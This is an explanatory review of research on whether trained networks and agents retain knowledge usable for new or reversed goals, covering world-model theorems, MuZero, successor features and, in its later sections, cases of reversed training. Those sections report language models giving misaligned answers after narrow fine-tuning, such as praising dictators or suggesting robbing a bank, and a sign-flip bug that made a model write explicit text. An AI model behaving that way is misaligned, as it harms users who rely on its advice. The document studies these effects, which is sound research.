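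The experiment shows that equal outputs don't guarantee equal organisation, but it is weaker evidence about how trained networks adapt. It changed individual weights at random, whereas gradient descent learns from examples and can change many weights together. It also compared a network from one ordinary training run with a network that people had selected over many generations, partly because its variations looked good. The trained network saw every point of its only picture, so there were no unseen cases where representing symmetry would have helped. A network trained to draw many skulls might learn a single, shared representation of symmetry.

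### Whether small models tell us about large ones

Both studies draw much of their evidence from small networks with narrow training, and critics have questioned whether that evidence applies to large general models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling Vafa's orbit predictor a "foundation model", since it is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. A model with a trillion weights might succeed where one with 100 million fails. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the claim, saying the team asked whether models have yet made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether they can.

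Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. It labelled the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law had almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so the test mainly shows that they didn't recognise that it applied. The researchers couldn't fine-tune the models, and newer ones have replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about large models in general.

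Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in language models' mistakes. In their tests, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Kumar and colleagues also cite work showing that Othello-GPT updates its board with many narrow rules, each for a particular move and arrangement of discs. The mistakes in counting and drawing are consistent with fractured knowledge, but a model could also fail at the ape's hand because it has seen few pictures of ape hands.

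Kumar and colleagues allow for two explanations when a mistake disappears in a later model. The model may have unified its separate mechanisms, or it may have learned enough special cases to hide the gaps. Better behaviour therefore can't refute the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test without looking inside the model.

The training objective is probably a more important difference between these networks and general models than size. The orbit predictor's loss rewarded only positions, and more weights would not change that. A language model has to predict the text of physics problems, so its loss also rewards getting forces right. By Meng and colleagues' refinement lemma, adding tasks can only increase the distinctions a model needs. The results on orbits and board games are therefore better evidence about narrow objectives than about small models, and they would probably hold for a much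 larger network trained only on orbits.

It's less clear whether broad training would also reduce fracture. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on, to see whether it eventually uses a single representation of symmetry for all of them. They think it might, but the network could instead learn more special cases and still draw every skull correctly.

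## Agents trained on reward

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so it can choose well only if its choices take some account of what each action leads to. To serve a new goal, an agent therefore needs both features that keep the right distinctions and information about the consequences of actions, including actions it had no reason to take under the old goal.

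Researchers use the term "world model" for several things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. That would include Othello-GPT's representation of the board. A stricter sense, which matters more for changing goals, concerns transitions. If an agent takes action a in state s, the probability that it ends up in state s′ is

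P(s′ | s, a)

Anyone who has these probabilities for every state and action can work out a plan for any goal defined on those states, including the reverse of the original goal. A policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, may contain much less information. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent agents could do without a model, because the world is its own best model and they can look at it again after each action.

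### One goal or many

An agent trained on a single reward receives no description of its goal and responds only to its situation. A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal as part of its input and is rewarded for pursuing that goal. For example, a robot of the first kind might learn only to fetch coffee, while one of the second kind might learn to fetch whatever someone names.

Meng and colleagues' refinement lemma implies that the second robot must distinguish at least as many situations as the first, if coffee is one of the things it may have to fetch. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that if an agent of this kind is good enough at enough goals, an accurate world model can be recovered from its behaviour.

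The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a chosen state, or take a chosen action there, immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these sub-goals in sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

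The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues define a bounded goal-conditioned agent by its failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 90% of the time.

Theorem 1 says that someone can then estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate, and n is more than 1, then

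|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Take a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that does as well as possible on all goals up to depth 51. The largest possible error is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1. The same formula gives these other cases:

| Transition probability | Failure rate | Depth | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
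| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

An agent that fails fairly often can still contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But for the rare event in the last row, the error can be twice the probability itself, so the agent might behave as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one that handles only short goals, doesn't have to learn such transitions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's model would be accurate enough for a new goal that depends on a rare event.

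### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability p, and that the agent can always return and push it again. Its goal has two alternatives:

- press the left button, then have the door open on at most r of 25 pushes
- press the right button, then have the door open on more than r of 25 pushes

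The first button the agent presses shows which alternative it is pursuing. Each push counts as one sub-goal and its result as another, and the button adds one more, which makes the depth 51.

When r is 0, the right button is almost always the better choice, since the door will probably open at least once in 25 pushes. When r is 25, the left button can't fail. The best possible agent switches from right to left when r reaches the median number of openings, which is 12 or 13 if p is 0.5 and 20 if p is 0.8. Dividing the switch point by 25 gives an estimate of p, which in the first case is 0.48 or 0.52. This is much closer to p than the theorem's guarantee of an error within 0.1, because the bound is loose for an agent that makes no mistakes.

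An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are almost equally likely to succeed, so the point where it switches between them gives a less exact estimate. It can't often choose wrongly when one alternative is much more likely to succeed, because its failure rate would then exceed δ. Repeating the test for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. The tester only needs to observe the agent's behavior, not the inside of its network.

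### Immediate goals and imperfect agents

Theorem 2 covers agents that are competent only at goals they have to achieve with their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. It would make the same choice whether the two best actions worked 90% and 50% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all immediate goals whatever value a given transition probability has, so no procedure could recover that probability from the agent's behaviour. Some of these agents may learn a world model anyway, but they don't need one to be competent.

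In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and made them more competent by giving them longer records. At every goal depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee in Theorem 1 didn't apply. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle. Good average performance was therefore enough to recover the probabilities in this case, though the environment was very small.

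### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn a world model to be good at many long-horizon goals, even if it is trained without an explicit one. They add that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also leaves open how the agent's features encode the world model. Richens and colleagues infer that the network's activity must encode it, since that activity determines the policy. But they estimate p by comparing the agent's answers to many different goals, and for any one goal the features only have to lead to the right button. The value of p could therefore be spread over the network's responses to all 26 versions of the bet, with no layer that holds it for any single input. The information exists, but a simple probe might not be able to read it.

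The most important assumption here is that the agent is competent at many goals. It plays the same role as the varied later problems in Wentworth's theorem, and the argument can't begin without it. A chess program trained only to win has no input for a goal, so nobody could offer it the two bets. The argument therefore doesn't apply to such a program, and we need experiments to find out whether it has a world model.

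An agent that can pursue new goals may still fail in a new environment. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. An agent can be optimal for every goal in one fixed environment without that knowledge, so adapting to a new goal requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment.

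### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof required an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the complete state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both requirements in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which often choose partly at random during training and rarely see the complete state.

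For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. The door example shows why. An agent that picks a button by tossing a coin achieves one of the two alternatives exactly half the time, whatever p is. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tosser satisfies the definition with δ = 0.5 and needs no information about the door. Below that limit, with N pushes, Cifuentes proves that

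|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]. For p = 0.5, 25 pushes and no failures, the largest error is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for an agent that doesn't randomise. So random choice makes the recovered model less accurate but doesn't remove the need for one.

Cifuentes also reduces how general the agent has to be. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents competent at every goal up to depth n, although their proof uses only a small set of these goals. Each goal in that set is complicated, because "at most r of 25" and "more than r of 25" together cover all of the roughly 34 million possible series of 25 results. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough. This competence assumption is easier to satisfy, but the agent still has to be good at many different goals.

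### A model trained only to predict reward

DeepMind's MuZero is a useful test of what an agent learns from a single reward because it has a separate part that predicts future outcomes. Trained separately for each game, it reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, and did very well at Atari video games.

MuZero's first network turns the current situation into features. A second network uses those features and a possible action to predict the next situation's features and the reward for getting there. A third estimates how valuable a situation is and which actions look promising. A tree search uses all three to explore possible futures before the agent acts.

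During training, MuZero predicts the results of actions the agent actually took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the actual one, the predicted value with a better estimate, and the predicted action probabilities with those produced by the search. No term compares the predicted state with what the agent observed next. If the walls of a game changed colour without affecting the score, MuZero's representation could leave out the colour without increasing the loss.

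*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates this training to value equivalence. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies if they make the same predictions about how much reward each of those policies will earn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a small model may therefore be good enough for a restricted set of policies even if it describes the environment inadequately. Reusing the model for a larger set of policies places more requirements on it, much as adding tasks does in the refinement lemma.

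He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far MuZero achieves even this limited aim. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned.

The predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate over short periods and got steadily worse over longer ones. The researchers then tested every possible series of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three games and at every stage of training, the model's error was larger for series the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved early in training also made large errors about the agent's later, better behaviour in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in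 Breakout, possibly because the researchers tested only five steps ahead.

He and colleagues tested how much the errors matter for planning by removing the network's suggestions about promising actions, so that the search considered all actions equally. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so the search relied on the model alone. The search still partly succeeded in Cart Pole, though it did much worse than a search using the game's true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, planning did somewhat better than following the suggestions without search in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout. The suggestions apparently kept the search close to actions the agent usually takes, where the model is accurate.

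This makes it hard to reuse MuZero's model for a different goal. An agent with a reversed goal would have to choose the actions that the original agent avoids, and the model is least accurate about those. The model's stored values would not help either, because they are based on the agent continuing to pursue the original reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim that networks lose unrewarded information, because the errors were in predicting reward, which MuZero's loss trains the model to do. The model mispredicted the rewards of unusual actions at least partly because the agent had seldom taken them, and a model trained to predict every pixel might have made similar mistakes. He and colleagues suggest that such a model could do better because it learns more from each observation, but they didn't test one. They also warn against applying their conclusions to other kinds of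 model-based agent. Researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same record of varied actions to separate the effect of the loss from that of experience.

### Probing agents that play Atari

Another way to test the claim is to check whether an agent's features encode facts about the game that are visible on the screen. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) made this possible for 22 games. The Atari console stored each game's state in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used published analyses of the games' code to work out which bytes held values such as the score, the number of lives, and the positions of the player, enemies and balls. They could then label every frame automatically and fit linear probes.

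Most of their study concerns encoders trained on game frames without reward. In an appendix, they also probed agents trained to play with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly, without a separate model of the game. The table gives the average F1 score over all 22 games, on frames recorded while trained agents played.

| Features | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.11 |
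| Agent trained on reward for 50 million frames | 0.27 |
| Untrained network | 0.38 |
| Network trained to compress and reconstruct frames | 0.38 |
| Network trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.54 |
| Best network trained to match consecutive frames | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the labels themselves | 0.78 |

Training on reward made the state of the game harder to read from the network than it was with random weights. The state was harder to read from the trained agent than from the untrained network in 20 of the games, equally hard in Asteroids, and easier only in Tennis. In five games, including Tennis, the agents earned no points or finished with a negative score, so they had learned little about playing well. Without those five games, the average scores for reading the state barely change, to 0.26 for the trained agents and 0.35 for the untrained network.

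In Pong, the probes failed to detect information that the agent needed for its reward, so low probe scores may not mean that reward training discards whatever the reward doesn't need. Two players in Pong hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the trained agent won by 21 points to nil, the best result possible. It can't have done that without using the position of the ball. Yet the probes scored 0.09 on its features, hardly better than the 0.02 from guessing the most common value.

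The agent might represent the ball's position relative to its paddle, which is what it needs to move. Each probe had to predict an exact position out of 256 possible values, which a relative position doesn't provide. Linear probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT failed for a similar reason. The probed layer was also the last one before the agent's choice of action, and earlier layers may have kept the positions. The results are therefore good evidence that reward training puts information into a form suited to the task, but weak evidence that the information is gone. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need thorough study with other agents.

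Networks trained without reward also represented some properties poorly. In Boxing, a network that learns to encode the on-screen clock can match frames from the same moment without learning anything else. One such network scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's two coordinates. Networks trained to predict pixels represented balls and missiles poorly, because these objects cover so few pixels that mistakes about them hardly affect the loss. Reward-free objectives therefore still favour some properties over others. Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that an easy property can crowd out a harder one.

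### Separating behaviour from reward

The agents described so far mix their knowledge of the consequences of their actions with their reward. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) designed agents that keep the two separate. Their method applies when the environment stays the same and only the reward changes.

They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step:

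r = φ · w

Here φ might list how many circles and squares the agent has just picked up, and w gives the reward for each. Now fix a policy π. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in total if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. These totals are the successor features. Because the weights are the same at every step, the value of the action is just

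Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The first factor depends on the environment and the agent's behaviour, and the second depends only on the goal. When the goal changes, the agent can replace the weights and evaluate its old behaviour under the new goal without taking another step in the environment.

Suppose an agent has learned two routes through a building but not a third. Under the original goal, a circle is worth +1 and a square −1.

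| Route | Circles | Squares | Original score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (learned) | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| South (learned) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| West (never learned) | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

After the weights are reversed, the agent multiplies its stored totals by the new weights and correctly finds that south is now better than north. The west route would be best, but the agent has no totals for it, and reversing the weights doesn't produce them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) likewise distinguishes between evaluating known policies under a new reward and improving on them.

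Barreto and colleagues improve on an agent's stored policies by having it compare, at every step, the value of each action under each policy and take the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good at the new task as every stored policy, apart from a loss in performance caused by errors in the stored values. It can be better than all of them, because the agent can follow one policy for part of the way and another for the rest. But an agent that has stored only its original policy would still choose the wrong door in the earlier two-door example.

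A second theorem limits how far the new behaviour can fall short of the best possible. Let w be the new weights and wⱼ the weights of a task for which the agent has already stored an optimal policy. If the stored values are exact, then

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from w to the nearest wⱼ)

where φ_max is the greatest length of φ. The agent is therefore sure to do well on tasks close to one it has learned. A reversed goal is as far away as a goal with weights of the same size can be. The distance from w to −w is twice the length of w, which makes the bound 4φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ). But no two policies can ever differ by more than half that amount, because the value of any policy lies between −φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ) and +φ_max‖w‖/(1 − γ). For an agent that has learned only the original goal, the theorem guarantees nothing about the reversed one.

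The method worked well when the agent had learned varied tasks. In one experiment, agents moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned over twice as much reward on average as agents using an earlier method of reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as agents using ordinary value learning. Each reward was drawn at random from between −1 and 1, so the agents accumulated behaviours for both seeking and avoiding each class.

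In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 target positions also got better at reaching 8 others. The researchers had given it features that measured its distance from all 12 targets. The result therefore shows that an agent can use such features for goals it hasn't practised, but not that training on 4 targets would have produced them. In the four-room experiment, some agents learned their own features from 20 tasks with different rewards and performed just as well.

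Features are harder to reuse for a new goal they don't cover. If φ counts circles and squares but ignores colour, no choice of weights can express a preference for red. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that some guarantees remain even when the features can't express the new reward exactly. These guarantees are useful if the new reward is close to one the features can express, but much less useful if it depends entirely on colour.

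### Agents that can reach any state

Goal-conditioned agents avoid part of this problem by practising on a very large family of goals. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, train agents to reach any state from any other as quickly as possible, using a fixed record of past behaviour. They ask how best to describe the goal to the agent, and their answer is to describe a state by how long it takes to get there from every other state:

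φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)]

Here g is the goal state and d(s, g) is the shortest time from s to g. Real environments have too many states to list them all, so in practice a network learns a compact representation from which it can estimate the distances.

Park and colleagues prove that the exact list contains enough information for the best possible goal-reaching behaviour and leaves out irrelevant noise. For example, two photographs of a robot arm in the same pose, one with a background lamp on and one with it off, have the same list if the lamp has no effect on the arm and isn't part of the goal. The method consistently improved performance on 20 simulated robot movement and manipulation tasks, some using images and some using exact measurements.

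When an action always has the same result in a given state, the complete set of distances contains a map of the environment, because two states are one step apart exactly when some action leads from the first to the second. Someone could use that map to plan how to avoid a state as easily as how to reach it. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at reaching a wide range of goals must have knowledge that would serve other goals too. However, a trained network only approximates the distances, and the experiments tested agents on reaching states but didn't test them on avoiding states.

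Even this large family of goals does not cover every task. The code for a goal is the same whether the lamp is on or off. Park and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for reaching poses, but it means the code cannot be used to request a pose with the lamp on. Reaching a state is also a narrower goal than maximising an arbitrary reward, which might depend on everything that happens along the way.

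## Systems whose goal was reversed

Direct tests of a reversed goal are rare, and some of the best-known cases were accidents or were meant as warnings. The important questions in each case are what the system reused, what further training changed, and whether the reversed goal needed a category the system lacked.

### Reversed rules and new rules in psychology

Psychologists compared reversed goals with new ones long before anyone did so with large neural networks. *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving* (Kendler and Kendler, 1962) discusses experiments in which a learner chooses between objects that differ in size and brightness and is rewarded for choosing, for example, the large one. After the learner has mastered this, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so.

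| Object | Original rule: large | Reversed rule: small | New rule: black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | yes | no | yes |
| Large white | yes | no | no |
| Small black | no | yes | yes |
| Small white | no | yes | no |

A learner that stored a separate answer for each object would have to change all four answers after the reversal but only two after the switch to the new rule. A learner that sorted the objects by size could handle the reversal by keeping its two groups and swapping their answers.

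Rats generally took longer to learn the reversed rule than the new one, while adult humans learned the reversed rule faster. Young children fell in between. To explain this, the Kendlers proposed that adults first respond to a property, often by naming it to themselves, and then attach an answer to it.

Fast reversal is evidence that a learner has a reusable category. Slow reversal is harder to interpret, because even a learner with such a category starts with every answer wrong and has to unlearn its old habit.

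### A reward with the wrong sign

The best-known reversal in a language model was a programming mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive, happy continuations of passages from books. Human raters chose the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce continuations with high scores.

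A high score alone doesn't guarantee readable text. When the researchers trained a model on a positive-sentiment score and nothing else, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

R = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here ρ is the probability that the original model gives to the continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A continuation that the original model would almost never write incurs a large penalty, however high its score.

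Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug flipped the sign of the reward during an overnight training run of their language model. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty used in training, so the model learned to write natural text with the lowest possible score. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only such content, even after innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

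To see why both signs mattered, suppose that only four continuations are possible and β is 0.5. When the penalty works normally, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), where r is the score. Reversing only the sign of the score changes this to ρ × exp(−r/β).

| Continuation | Original probability | Score | After intended training | After reversing only the score |
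|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.30 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.002 |
| Plain | 0.65 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Offensive | 0.05 | −3 | below 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Gibberish | one in a billion | −1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Reversing the sign of all of R instead turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. A policy that always wrote the offensive continuation would then earn 3 + 0.5 × log(20), or about 4.5. A policy that always wrote gibberish would earn more, 1 + 0.5 × log(1,000,000,000), or about 11.4. The outcome Ziegler's team describes makes sense if the bug reversed the whole reward and then reversed the penalty a second time, restoring its original effect.

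The reward model had already learned to recognise the content that raters disliked, so the reversed training needed no new category and used the same scores with the opposite sign. Raters named only the best of four continuations, but the reward model scored every continuation, so it ranked the bad ones too. This avoided the problem in the three-move example, where an agent that has learned only the best move can't find the worst. The ranking was probably less exact among the worst continuations, because a continuation that already loses nearly every comparison has little effect on the reward model's training loss.

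The language model, by contrast, was trained further, and all its weights could change. GPT-2 had probably already learned much of what it needed from a large collection of web pages. In the normal sentiment runs, the penalty kept the average of log(π/ρ) near 10 for continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model therefore made a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely as the original model did, or only about 1.5 times as likely per token. Training on this scale mostly makes the model more likely to write things it could already write.

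The case is weaker evidence about changing the goal of a finished system. The faulty run seems to have started from the ordinary language model, which had never pursued the intended goal, so only the score was reversed. Ziegler and colleagues also describe the accident in a single paragraph, without measurements, so nobody can tell whether the reversed goal was easier or harder to learn than the intended one.

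In 2022, Urbina and colleagues deliberately reversed an explicit score in a system for designing medicines, as a warning. The score normally penalised molecules with high predicted toxicity, and they made it reward those molecules instead, using the same toxicity predictor. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that this showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but did not show that the molecules would be toxic, since nobody made or tested them.

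In both cases, one part produced the results and a separate part judged them. Successor features similarly separate an agent's reward weights from its knowledge of what its behaviour leads to. A separate judging part is easy to reverse, and the producing part can then learn from the reversed judgments.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some language models have come to behave contrary to their earlier training although nobody reversed a score. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

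The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Betley's team found them in 20% of samples for eight selected questions and 6% for 48 preregistered questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

As a control, Betley and colleagues used almost the same insecure code but presented it as material for a course on computer security. Models fine-tuned on this version showed much less broad misalignment. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not only on learning to write insecure code.

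This is at most a partial reversal, because the fine-tuning objective was to imitate certain answers and most of the model's replies to the selected questions stayed acceptable. But the model's earlier training had discouraged the kind of misaligned replies it did give, so we can again ask where the features for the opposite behaviour came from.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they made three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become misaligned. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and the subtle ones caused slightly more. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly could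 rob a bank.

The fine-tuning may have reversed the model's preference between harmful and harmless answers, but the model probably did not learn that distinction from safety training. It most likely learned it from the text it was trained on before its training as an assistant. To test the role of safety training, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

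The researchers also got the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model more when its own answers were wrong. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues argue that a model could hardly learn a broad pattern of bad behaviour from so little information unless it already represented that pattern. This argument is reasonable, though rewards over many answers can still teach a model a good deal.

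### Finding the features before the change

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into components (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and picked the 1,000 components whose activity had increased most. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the component to the layer's activity while the model writes.

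Ten components had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Such characters, including a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

Successfully steering the original model is good evidence that a usable feature existed before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on text from the model's original training, so it could represent later changes only in terms of components it had already learned. The comparison might therefore have missed a feature that fine-tuning created. The subtraction test partly addresses this concern. If removing an old feature restored good behaviour, any new feature must have worked at least partly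 through the old ones.

Nadaf avoids the problem by looking for the features before any misaligned model exists. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's activity while processing the answer therefore came from the description of the speaker.

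Nadaf summarised these differences for each of four subjects with four directions in a layer of 5,120 units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker in partly the same way across subjects such as code and sport. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

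Nadaf then intervened in two ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the shared directions removed from the model's activity | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with the shared directions added at full strength | 45.4% |

Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference, and adding a random direction of the same size to the original model did not produce misalignment.

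The last row of the table is the best evidence for reuse, since that model had no fine-tuning on bad data. The result with the directions removed is less convincing than it looks, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it had nothing to generalise to other subjects, so the absence of broad misalignment doesn't show that the directions are specifically responsible for the generalisation.

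*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes work by Casademunt and colleagues, who removed chosen directions while fine-tuning models on insecure code but left them in place during testing. Broad misalignment fell about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. Fine-tuning with the directions blocked apparently changed these models in some other way that spread much less to behavior outside coding.

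Nadaf also measured the first step of training. A step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The difference was only about 7% of the movement that both kinds of code produced, and by one measure a first step on ordinary friendly chat pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than a step on insecure code. The first step is therefore weak evidence that training picked up the persona.

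After full training on code, the difference disappeared or reversed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So the educational control that defines emergent misalignment in GPT-4o did not work in this smaller model, and the mechanism may differ between the two models.

### Whether fine-tuning built something new

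The rival reading is that bad behaviour on unrelated questions is a by-product of training. Fine-tuning changes many weights to fit the narrow task, and because some of those weights also affect other behaviour, the model develops a new tendency. On this view, the resemblance to a villain may only be our way of describing the result.

The two readings predict different results when researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. If the data are evidence about what kind of character is speaking, broad misalignment should increase, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence than bad advice on one. If broad misalignment is only a by-product, there is no obvious reason for it to increase. Nadaf found that spreading the data over four subjects did increase it, by more than combining separately trained changes or the variety of the data alone could explain.

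By contrast, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that the breadth of the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. If bad data only switched on an existing feature, the breadth should depend less on how training changes the weights. Nadaf also tried to remove the tendency afterwards by editing the fine-tuned weights in three ways, but all three left it in place. The tendency is therefore not confined to the part of the weights where Nadaf looked for it, which does not fit easily with the simplest version of the persona account.

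Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where the features come from. In four open models, they found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in the original models and brought misaligned models close to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for the ones most closely related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful machines or people.

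However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. One explanation is that a model can process text about a villain, or even write a villain, without answering users as one. Questions and answers train it to give the replies itself, which may connect an existing feature to its role as an assistant. The documents might also be a poor guide to the feature's origin, since a text can strongly activate a feature that the model learned from other texts.

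The two readings can therefore both be partly right. The steering experiments, on models from several developers, make it very likely that features for malicious characters existed before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have added a tendency to use them when answering ordinary questions. In the terms used for Ziegler's model, the model reused its categories, and training changed the situations in which it acted on them. Nadaf started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the shared directions came from pretraining or from instruction tuning.

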